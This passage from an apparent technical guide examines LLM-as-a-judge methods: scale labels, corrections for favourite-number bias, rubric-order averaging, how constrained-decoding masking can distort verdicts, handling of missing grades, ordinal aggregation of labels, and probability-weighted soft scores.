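Toxicity scores changed the most. On the −2 to +2 scale, the prompt defined 0 as the middle, but the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic" and so put many more texts in the most toxic third. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people also reacted to negative numbers, choosing the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. For a quality that can only be absent or present to some degree, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers, whose lowest label means the quality is absent.

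A judge can also miss a change in the wording of the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. A small language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the response stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses by Gemma and 32.2% for responses by LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a response that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives a wrong dose". This seems unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts, though, because the researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand.

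### Correcting for favourite numbers

Newer judges, like older ones, give certain numbers disproportionately often. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found that three judges scoring from 0 to 100 gave multiples of five between 75% and 99.6% of the time.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether this bias toward certain numbers comes from alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. They had four small models grade translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, before and after alignment. The aligned versions often gave mostly 8s regardless of the text's quality, while the raw versions spread their grades out.

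On translation, however, the aligned version of a model correlated better with human scores than the raw version in 24 of 28 comparisons. All four exceptions involved Gemma, whose grades were the most concentrated. On English–German translation, its correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.08 after alignment. Some of the spread in the raw models' grades may be randomness, since those models follow instructions poorly. Raising the temperature also spread out the aligned models' grades without reliably improving their agreement with human scores.

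*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* proposes measuring the preference directly and removing it from the label distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the judge for a random whole number within the range of the scale, using ten differently worded prompts. In the better version of the method, the instructions for the grading task come before this request.
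2. Record the probability of each number and average over the ten prompts. Call the result P_random(y) for the number y. A judge with no favourites would give every number the same probability, U(y), which is 0.2 on a five-point scale.
3. Calculate a correction for each number, B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y). It is negative for numbers that the judge favours and positive for those it avoids.
4. When the judge grades an answer, add λB(y) to the logit of each label before the softmax. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction, and the developer chooses it on answers that already have human scores.

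The method multiplies each label's probability by (U/P_random)^λ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the judge gave the labels 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose 4 makes up 40% of the judge's random numbers and each other label makes up 15%. With λ = 1, the probability of 4 is multiplied by 0.5 and the others by 1.33. After rescaling, 4 has a probability of 0.17 and 3 has the highest, at 0.38, so the output changes from 4 to 3. The probability-weighted average changes much less, from 3.73 to 3.65.

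The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the probability-weighted average as the score both with and without the correction. These are the average rank correlations with human scores for the version that includes the task instructions:

| Task | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 |
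| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 |

Most of the large gain on sentence similarity comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained only 0.02 on average. An older and simpler correction, which measures the judge's bias by having it grade a meaningless input such as "N/A", did better on two of the four tasks.

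The method barely helped when judges scored helpfulness, the task closest to ordinary chatbot grading. Most judges gave too many 3s on this task, but they did not produce 3 unusually often when generating random numbers, so the correction made 3s even more common. A judge can therefore overuse a label for reasons other than a general bias towards that number.

### Comparing the remedies by cost and gain

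Besides this correction, a developer can average grades over both directions of the scale or over several orders of the rubric. The experiments used different judges, benchmarks and correlation measures, so the gains below are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Calls per answer | Average gain in correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average the normal and reversed scales | 2 | 0.015 |
| Average ten orders of the rubric | 10 | 0.038 |
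| Correct for favourite numbers | 1, plus ten prompts per task | 0.008 to 0.096, depending on the task |

Averaging the two directions raised the correlation with human judgments in 13 of 14 cases. On benchmarks with a known better answer, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases, by up to 3.3 percentage points. But these comparisons are between two runs and one, and a second run can help even if it uses the same direction as the first.

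*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* therefore also compares mixed runs with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, in 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. Mixing did not clearly beat both in any combination. On RewardBench, for example, Gemma-4-31B was 2.8 points more accurate with mixed runs than with two normal runs, but only 0.2 points more accurate than with two reversed runs. So the evidence that mixing the directions cancels a bias is weak.

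Averaging over rubric orders has better support, because its gain of 0.038 was measured against the same number of runs in one fixed order. The gain was clear in 8 of 12 cases, mostly for judges with a strong position preference. A developer doesn't need all ten runs, because three orders gave 70% of the improvement over a single run and five gave 87%. Ten repeats of the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set.

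Li and colleagues advise against random orders because shuffling lowered accuracy for most of their judges. But they took only one grade per answer from a shuffled rubric, so any error from the order stayed in the grade. Xu and colleagues averaged several grades, which lets errors from different orders partly cancel. Shuffling makes sense only when each answer can be graded several times.

The correction for favourite numbers needs the least computation of the three at grading time, but it requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and a set of human scores for choosing λ. In the experiments these sets had between 208 and 1,500 items, and the chosen λ did not always work as well on new data. When the researchers allowed values of λ up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, which was lower than with no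 correction.

For most judges it is sensible to keep the usual numerals, with the highest for the best answer, and to add a worked example for each end of the scale. The examples require no extra calls, but Xu and colleagues tested their effect on position preference, not on agreement with people. A developer can then grade about 100 answers twice with the normal rubric and once with its list shuffled. If shuffling changes hardly more grades than the rerun did, averaging over orders will help little. If it changes many more, averaging grades over three random orders is the best-supported remedy, and it needs no token probabilities or human scores.

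## Forcing the answer into a fixed format

After a developer chooses the labels, a program has to find one of them in the judge's reply. A judge told to return its grade in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can easily read, may instead write "I'd give this a 4", leave out a closing bracket or use a label that isn't on the list. The simplest precaution is to describe the format in the prompt, and most judges follow it most of the time. A more careful pipeline also checks each reply and runs the judge again if the check fails. Constrained decoding, the strictest option, blocks every token that would break the format.

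Commercial services offer two forms of constrained decoding. JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. A JSON schema also fixes the field names and their permitted values, so it can limit the grade to the label set. How well this works depends on the software. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of real schemas, and the best system supported twice as many as the worst. One of the six, Outlines, often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for schemas with features such as lists of permitted values. A list of five labels is much simpler than most of those schemas, so a judge should rarely have these problems.

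The rule behind constrained decoding is short. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. A token is allowed if at least one valid reply begins with the text so far plus that token. This step is called masking.

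Masking is fairly harmless when every label is a single token. Suppose the digits 1 to 5 share 90% of the probability and the word "four" has the other 10%. Masking removes "four" and divides each digit's probability by 0.9, so the most likely digit stays the same. However, this spreads the 10% across all five digits instead of adding it to 4, which is the same score as "four". That could change the result when 4 is a close second.

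### How masking can reverse a verdict

Labels of more than one token can cause a worse problem. Suppose a judge has to answer "Good" or "Not acceptable". At the first step, "Good" has a probability of 0.30, "Not" has 0.50, and tokens that begin neither label share the other 0.20. After "Not", the judge usually continues with "bad", and continues with "acceptable" only a fifth of the time.

| Label | Probability of the complete label | Share of valid replies | Share with masking |
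|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Not acceptable | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 25% | 62.5% |

Among complete permitted labels, "Good" is three times as probable as "Not acceptable". But at the first step the software checks only whether a word can begin a valid label, so it keeps both "Good" and "Not" and divides their probabilities by their total, 0.80. This raises the probability of "Not" from 0.5 to 0.625. At the next step "acceptable" is the only permitted continuation, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 1. Greedy decoding therefore picks "Not" and then "acceptable", even though "Good" is the more probable label.

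Without masking, the same judge would have written "Not bad", and the parser would have reported an unknown label. Masking instead produces a wrong grade in the correct format, which the parser accepts.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this distortion in general terms. To sample from the model's own distribution over valid outputs, a decoder must multiply each token's probability by the chance that a freely generated continuation ends up valid, which the paper calls expected future grammaticality. In the example, this chance is 1 for "Good" and 0.2 for "Not", which gives the correct weights of 0.30 and 0.10. Masking in effect treats every chance above zero as 1.

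They asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a format that permitted only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and after that the only permitted string was 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect of the same format on a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The format permits 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion also affects speculative decoding, a faster method in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

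An exact remedy is to let the model write freely, discard invalid replies and draw again. In the example, this would give "Good" 75% of the time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this is inefficient, and it becomes impractical when valid replies are rare. Park and colleagues propose a method that starts with ordinary masking and uses each sample to estimate how much probability leads to dead ends. Its output approaches the correct distribution as more samples are drawn. Another option is to train the model on the format. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that such training improved greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks.

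When a judge has a short list of labels, the developer can avoid these methods by choosing labels that are single tokens with different beginnings, such as "Good" and "Poor", or 1 to 5. Each permitted first token is then a complete label, so masking cannot favour a token that usually begins some other text. It is worth checking the labels with the model's own tokenizer and in their final position, because a preceding space or quotation mark can change how the text splits into tokens.

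Some models also split numbers into single digits, which can distort scores on a 1–10 scale. Suppose a judge gives 9 a probability of 0.35, 10 a probability of 0.25 and 1 a probability of 0.15. The first token "1" then has a probability of 0.40, because 1 and 10 both begin with it, and greedy decoding returns 10 although 9 is more likely. If labels must be longer than one token and the service provides token probabilities, the developer can multiply the probabilities of each label's tokens and compare the products.

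With greedy decoding, masking does not change a reply that would have fit the format anyway, because each of its tokens was already both permitted and the most probable. The share of verdicts that masking can change is therefore no larger than the share of replies that break the format without it, provided that the prompt stays the same and the server computes the same probabilities. Judging a few hundred answers without masking is enough to estimate that share. If 1% of those replies are invalid, the distortion is hardly worth worrying about.

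### The dispute over format and accuracy

A separate worry is that a strict format makes a model reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with JSON and two similar formats on reasoning and classification tasks. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over several wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Plain text | JSON, no fields specified | JSON, fields specified |
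|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

In this comparison the prompt only asked for the format, so masking did not cause these large losses. Tam and colleagues also argue that parsing failures were not the main cause. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, LLaMA-3-8B lost 38 points with JSON, although only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse. The argument is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku, since 60% of its JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse and its accuracy fell by about 64 points.

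The order of the fields is one clear way a fixed format can affect answers. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply to the last-letter task, so it answered before writing any reasoning.

Two other results in the paper received less attention. On classification tasks, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. And with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, enforcing a schema did better than only asking for JSON on all three reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.7% with an enforced schema, 87.2% when only asked for JSON, and 94.6% in plain text. On the other two tasks, the schema's advantage over asking was small compared with the variation between prompts.

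The makers of Outlines published a reply in 2024, *Say What You Mean*. According to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained outputs was unfair. Geng and colleagues reported in 2025 that constrained decoding consistently improved accuracy, by up to 4%, even on GSM8K. They were not entirely neutral, because they released their benchmark through the project behind Guidance, the constrained-decoding system that performed best in it.

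Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that masking itself does harm. If a model would naturally begin with "Ok" but the format requires a bracket, the permitted tokens have very little probability. Masking then forces the model into an unlikely opening, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that opening. Each step changes the model's distribution by log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens before masking. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. These changes add up over the reply.

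The proposed remedy is to let the model write a free draft, then produce the constrained output with that draft in its context. Across six models and four datasets, this raised the average share of replies that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. A one-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K.

These gains may have more to do with working through the problem before answering than with masking. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the method with a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, in a format with a single field for the answer. The constrained model returns 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. With a draft, it returns the correct answer, 14. A model that has to answer immediately could easily make the same mistake without masking.

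Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in October 2026 by keeping the prompt and the required format the same and switching only the masking on or off. They also prove a theorem. Fix the prompt and the reasoning that precedes the answer. If the correct answer has probability P and the format permits it, then with masking its probability is

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where Z₁ to Z_T are the permitted shares of probability at each step along the correct answer. No share exceeds 1, so the result is never lower than P, and it is higher whenever masking removes something along the way.

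The theorem assumes that the prompt and reasoning stay the same, the format permits the right answer, and an unparsable answer counts as wrong. Even then, the most probable valid label may not remain the most probable, because masking also raises the probability of wrong labels. In the earlier example, "Good" rises from 0.30 to 0.375, as the theorem requires, but "Not acceptable" rises from 0.10 to 0.625. If "Good" is correct and the judge samples its replies, accuracy improves from 30% to 37.5%. But without masking, a developer who discards unreadable replies would get 75% accuracy on the rest, so for that developer masking halves accuracy.

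The treatment of unreadable replies also explains much of what happened in the experiments. These are three of the models on GSM8K, with the reasoning inside the JSON:

| Model | Readable without masking | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block marks, which many ordinary parsers remove. Gemma2-9B could evidently do the arithmetic, since it scored about 83% when it reasoned in free text. Masking let a strict parser read its replies but did not make it better at mathematics. Masking changed little where nearly all replies were already readable. It helped more when it also gave the model information about the answer, as in the last-letter task, where requiring exactly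 four letters raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%.

The recent evidence suggests that the prompt and the place where the model reasons matter more than masking. On GSM8K, eight of nine models did better when they reasoned freely and then switched to constrained JSON for the answer than when they reasoned inside the JSON, and the ninth did equally well both ways. The switch added fewer than 15 tokens. Reddy and colleagues diagnose the problem differently but recommend much the same order. A judge can also reason freely first and then give its score in constrained JSON.

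### Evidence from judging and similar tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where one slip in a long calculation makes the answer wrong. The results may not apply to grading, which ends in a choice from a few labels. The closest test, by Nguyen and colleagues, asked four small models whether film reviews were positive or negative. Limiting the reply to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth.

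They then blocked the two words the prompt asked for and allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", which lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points. A similar mismatch can easily arise in a judge when someone edits the rubric but forgets to update the schema, so it is safest to generate both from the same list of labels.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) studied approve-or-deny decisions, which resemble pass/fail grading. Eight models applied written rules to loan applications, course grade appeals and emergency triage, and some cases included an emotional plea that the rules declared irrelevant. The pleas lowered the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points when the models replied in JSON and by 0.8 points when they replied in free text. The difference between the formats is 0.2 points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

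The format therefore barely changed the models' resistance to emotional pleas, but this does not show that their decisions were equally accurate in both formats. The 95% interval around each effect also extends about 3.5 points in either direction, so the uncertainty is larger than the tiny difference suggests.

The program found a decision in 96% of JSON replies and 100% of free-text replies. But for about a fifth of the free-text replies, it took the first match in the text, so it could misread a sentence such as "I cannot approve this". Using a schema with two fields instead of four reduced the share of replies that failed to follow the required format from 5.6% to 2.1%.

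In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked 37 judge models for a verdict and an explanation in JSON, without constrained decoding. They dropped seven models, most of them very small, that produced valid JSON in fewer than 90% of replies. Few of the 37 consistently returned JSON without surrounding text. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets, so they rewrote their parser to keep it in the study.

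Most of the twelve judges in the final round formatted 99% of their replies correctly, but the failures clustered on particular items. On jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, models of up to 32 billion parameters formatted only 74% to 85% of replies correctly when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally refused to judge harmful content. Three judges, asked to choose between "similar" and "not_similar", invented the label "somewhat_similar". These models are one or two generations old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. This reasoning doesn't apply to refusals, which come from safety training and content filters rather than from lack of skill.

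Constrained decoding would have prevented the brackets and the invented label, but it would not have made the verdicts right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON with a required schema. GPT-5.4, first in the overall ranking, produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference. The highest match rate for any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. The matching is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and the company behind the benchmark entered a model of its own. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a parse rate near 100% is not evidence of correct grades.

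### How missing scores bias an average

Even a few lost grades can bias a judge's average, because they are seldom a random sample. The items that make a judge refuse or break the format also tend to be of unusual quality. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, and its grades would average 4 for 80 ordinary answers and 2 for 20 about dangerous topics, or 3.60 overall. If the judge's replies to ten of the answers about dangerous topics are unreadable, and those ten grades would also have averaged 2, leaving them out raises the overall average to 3.78.

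| What the program does with the ten failures | Average |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 3.78 |
| Enters a 1 for each | 3.50 |
| Enters a 3 for each | 3.70 |

If f is the share of missing grades, dropping them shifts the average by f × (average of the grades kept − average of the missing grades). Replacing them with a default grade d shifts it by f × (d − average of the missing grades). The first shift is zero only if the missing grades have the same average as the grades kept, and the second only if their average is d. A chatbot that provokes more refusals from the judge can therefore appear better than an equally good one that provokes fewer.

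Biskupski and Kleber's summary scores have a related weakness. They weighted each category of items by its number of usable replies, so a category counted for less the more often the judge failed to give a usable reply.

Retrying avoids gaps but can introduce bias. At temperature 0, the same prompt will often produce the same failure, so a retry needs either some randomness or a changed prompt. With randomness, the final grade comes only from replies that could be parsed. For example, suppose a judge is equally likely to pass or fail an answer, and its passing replies always parse. When it fails the answer, it quotes the offending passage, and stray quotation marks break the JSON in 40% of those replies. Retrying until the format is valid yields a pass 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of the time.

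Chun and Elkins found that Mistral-7B failed to give a usable decision more often in neutral cases (24.6%) than in those with an emotional plea (17.8%). Among usable replies, the approval rate was 2.6 points lower with a plea. Chun and Elkins calculated that the surplus of missing neutral replies could bias this difference by up to 5.8 points, so they treat the result as only suggestive. The 5.8-point limit may be too low, because it accounts only for the surplus. If every missing reply could have gone either way, the possible differences would span about 42 points.

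The same reasoning puts bounds on a pass rate. If 4% of grades are missing and 70% of the others are passes, the full pass rate lies between 67.2% and 71.2%. If a decision would be the same at both ends of that range, the missing grades don't matter, but otherwise someone should read the ungraded items.

Constrained decoding gives nearly every item a label, although Qwen3.5-27B still produced unreadable output in about 6% of constrained replies on one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because it reached the length limit. The larger concern is that a schema permitting only 1 to 5 forces a grade even when the answer is blank, the reference document is missing or the judge would have refused. No number on the scale is correct in these cases, so they don't meet the theorem's condition that the format permits the right answer.

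A "cannot judge" label solves this, if the rubric specifies when to use it and its first token differs from those of the other labels. The judge should not use it for answers that are merely difficult to judge. The program should exclude these cases from the average, count them separately for each system under test, and send them to a person if there are enough of them to change the result.

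## Turning labels into numbers

Once a judge has labelled every answer, a program usually turns the labels into numbers and averages them. This step can decide which system wins. Suppose a judge labels answers as wrong, partly correct or correct. System A gives a partly correct answer every time, while System B is wrong 60% of the time and correct 40% of the time. With 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, the winner depends on the credit for a partly correct one:

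| Credit for "partly correct" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Many programs use 0.5 for the middle label without discussion. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust a model's answers, offers a judge template that scores "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct" as 0, 0.5 and 1, and another that spaces five labels evenly from 0 to 1. These are reasonable defaults, but using them means assuming that the steps between neighbouring labels are equal.

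Labels such as these form an ordinal scale, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, so an average has a clear meaning. Numbering the labels 1 to 5 does not make their scale an interval one. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article analysing ordinal data from Likert-type ratings treated the steps between ratings as equal. They show that this assumption can create false effects, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two averages.

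Fortunately, it is easy to check whether the spacing matters for a given comparison. The difference between two averages is

average of A − average of B = Σ_k g_k × (A_k − B_k),

where g_k is the step in value from the label below k up to k, and A_k and B_k are the shares of each system's answers that have label k or better. If A_k is at least as large as B_k for every label, no choice of positive steps can put B ahead. In the example, all of A's answers are at least partly correct, compared with 40% of B's, but none of A's are fully correct, compared with 40% of B's. A leads on one count and B on the other, so the credit for partly correct answers decides the result.

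### Alternatives to a plain average

The simplest alternative is to report the share of answers with each label. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that score AI performance in different occupations, recommends publishing the full distribution of scores partly for this reason. Readers can then decide how much each label is worth to them. Someone who wants hints for homework may count a partly correct answer as half a success, while someone who needs a drug dose may count it as a failure.

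Rank methods use only the order of the labels. One such method repeatedly draws a random answer from each system and counts how often each system has the better label. System A wins 60% of these draws and System B wins 40%, however much credit partly correct answers get. But this method ignores how much better the winning answer is, and it can produce circular rankings. Suppose System C always gets a 3, System D gets a 5 in 40% of cases and a 2 in the rest, and System E gets a 4 in 60% of cases and a 1 in the rest. Then C beats D 60% of the time, D beats E 64% of the time, and E beats C 60% of the time.

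Ordinal regression estimates the spacing instead of assuming it. It treats each answer as having an unobserved quality θ, and each label as beginning at some threshold on the quality scale. In the graded response model, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies to judges, the probability of getting label k or better is

P(label ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))),

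where β_k is the threshold for label k and α measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. If the thresholds for the labels 2 to 5 are −2, −1, 0 and 3, label 4 covers three units of quality and label 3 only one. An average of the raw labels would miss this. A judge has to use a label before the model can estimate its threshold, however, so a judge that only gives 3, 4 and 5 has two thresholds instead of four.

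Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a related model that also estimates the difficulty of each prompt and the severity of each judge. They fitted it to MT-Bench scores and pairwise verdicts together. The resulting ranking ordered about 10% of chatbot pairs differently from a simpler ranking. But their model also corrected for answer position, answer length and the judge's bias toward models from its own provider, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the spacing between labels. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* is a tutorial on fitting such models, with worked examples.

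Ordinal regression estimates where a judge switches from one label to the next, on a scale that comes from the regression model's statistical assumptions. It does not measure how much a partly correct answer is worth to its user. Someone has to decide that separately, so ordinal regression cannot settle the argument about System A and System B.

### Adding up yes-or-no criteria

Another approach is to replace the single scale with a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. HealthBench works this way. Physicians wrote the criteria for each medical conversation and gave each one a number of points, which is negative for undesirable behaviour. The score for a response is

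score = (points for all the criteria it meets) / (total of the positive points).

Suppose a conversation about chest pain has these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 8 | Yes |
| Asks when the pain started | 5 | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −6 | Yes |

The response scores (8 + 3 − 6) / (8 + 5 + 3) = 5/16, or 0.31. A response can score below zero, but HealthBench clips the overall average to between 0 and 1.

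The judge no longer has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, but the point values rest on assumptions about how much each criterion matters. Here, calling an ambulance is worth as much as asking when the pain started and using plain language combined. Anyone can read that trade-off in the rubric and dispute it. Heavily weighted criteria also make the score sensitive to single mistakes, since a wrong verdict on the ambulance criterion would move this score by half the scale.

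### The soft score

So far the judge has supplied one label per answer or criterion. The soft score, the probability-weighted average from the running example, uses the whole label distribution instead:

soft score = Σ_k k × p_k.

Here are the answer from the running example, now called P, and another answer, Q:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Hard score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.73 |
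| Answer Q | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.20 |

P and Q get the same hard score, although the judge puts more probability on the higher labels for Q. The soft score is also less sensitive to small shifts in probability. Moving 0.03 of P's probability from 4 to 3 changes its hard score but lowers its soft score only from 3.73 to 3.70.

The soft score still assumes even spacing, because it averages the label values. This assumption doesn't change the ranking of P and Q, since Q has more probability at or above every label from 2 to 5. The soft score also hides how spread out the distribution is. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 produces a 3, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 3. Storing the standard deviation as well, or the whole distribution as JudgeMoE does, would show the difference.

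The soft score also depends on temperature. P's soft score is 3.73 at T = 1 and 3.85 at T = 0.5, and it approaches 4 as T approaches 0. The developer should therefore calculate the score from the probabilities at T = 1, even if the judge uses greedy decoding. The developer should also check whether the service applies the temperature before reporting probabilities.

### Does the soft score pick better answers?

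Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared hard and soft scores using four judges. In their main pointwise test, a judge graded two answers separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. Picking the better answer earned one point and a tie earned half a point. These are the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

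| Judge | Hard, after an explanation | Soft, after an explanation | Hard, label only | Soft, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

The soft score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, counting those with pairwise prompts and MT-Bench. The comparisons reused the same judges and answers, so they were not independent, but the pattern is consistent.

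Nearly all of the pointwise gain came from breaking ties. When the judges gave only a label, hard scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. Using soft scores on those pairs gained 72% and 69% of the available points, compared with 50% for leaving them tied. Breaking these ties added about 3.7 points to GPT-4o's overall accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's, out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1. Soft scores should therefore help most when a developer has to choose between individual answers.

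When GPT-4o graded on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, its hard scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Rounding the soft score to the nearest whole number on that scale gave 86.5% accuracy, so a developer who needs whole numbers can still benefit from the distribution.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a comparison that ignores the spacing between labels. It measures how often each answer would win if a label were drawn from each answer's distribution. GPT-4o reached 87.8% this way and Llama 78.9%, almost the same as with the soft score. The benefit thus comes from using the distribution and does not depend on evenly spaced labels.

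When the judge wrote an explanation first, the gain averaged 2.3 points across the four judges instead of 7.4. Explanations narrowed the distributions. On the 1–9 scale, they reduced the average standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.31 points for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.48 for Llama.

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of writing a favourable explanation and then giving a 4, and a 40% chance of writing a critical one and then giving a 3. The average score across all possible explanations is 3.6. With greedy decoding, the judge writes only the favourable explanation, and then puts nearly all the probability on 4. The soft score is therefore close to 4, because it includes the uncertainty left after that explanation but not the uncertainty about which explanation to write.

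The experiment used models that are now old and one prompt for each setting. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so soft scores probably help them less than the label-only results suggest.

### TrustJudge and contradictory verdicts

A judge's scores often contradict its own direct comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use soft scores to address this problem. They count a conflict when the scores and the comparison disagree about which of two answers is better, or when only one of them shows a tie. They argue that five-point hard scores cause many of these conflicts by giving answers of different quality the same number.

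They also prove that two label distributions, such as P and Q, can have the same hard score but different soft scores. But the proof does not show that the difference in soft scores corresponds to a difference in quality. Two different distributions can also have the same soft score, as in the example of the judge split between 1 and 5.

TrustJudge asks for a grade on a 100-point scale, makes the probabilities of the score tokens add up to 1, and converts the average back to the original range. It was tested against hard scores and an older kind of soft score that skips the second step. Skipping it lowers a score whenever other tokens take some of the probability. If the word "four" took 10% of the probability in the running example and the digits shared the rest in the same proportions, the unadjusted score would be 3.36 instead of 3.73. These are the shares of about 10,800 pairs with a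 conflict:

| Judge | Hard score | Older soft score | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

The older soft score provides most of the improvement, and TrustJudge's additions contribute another 0.4 to 1.6 points. Part of the improvement doesn't require better grading. Two tied hard scores count as a conflict when the direct comparison picks a winner, and breaking such ties with a coin toss would remove half of these conflicts. The drop in conflicts is therefore weaker evidence of better grading than the accuracy gains on RewardBench.

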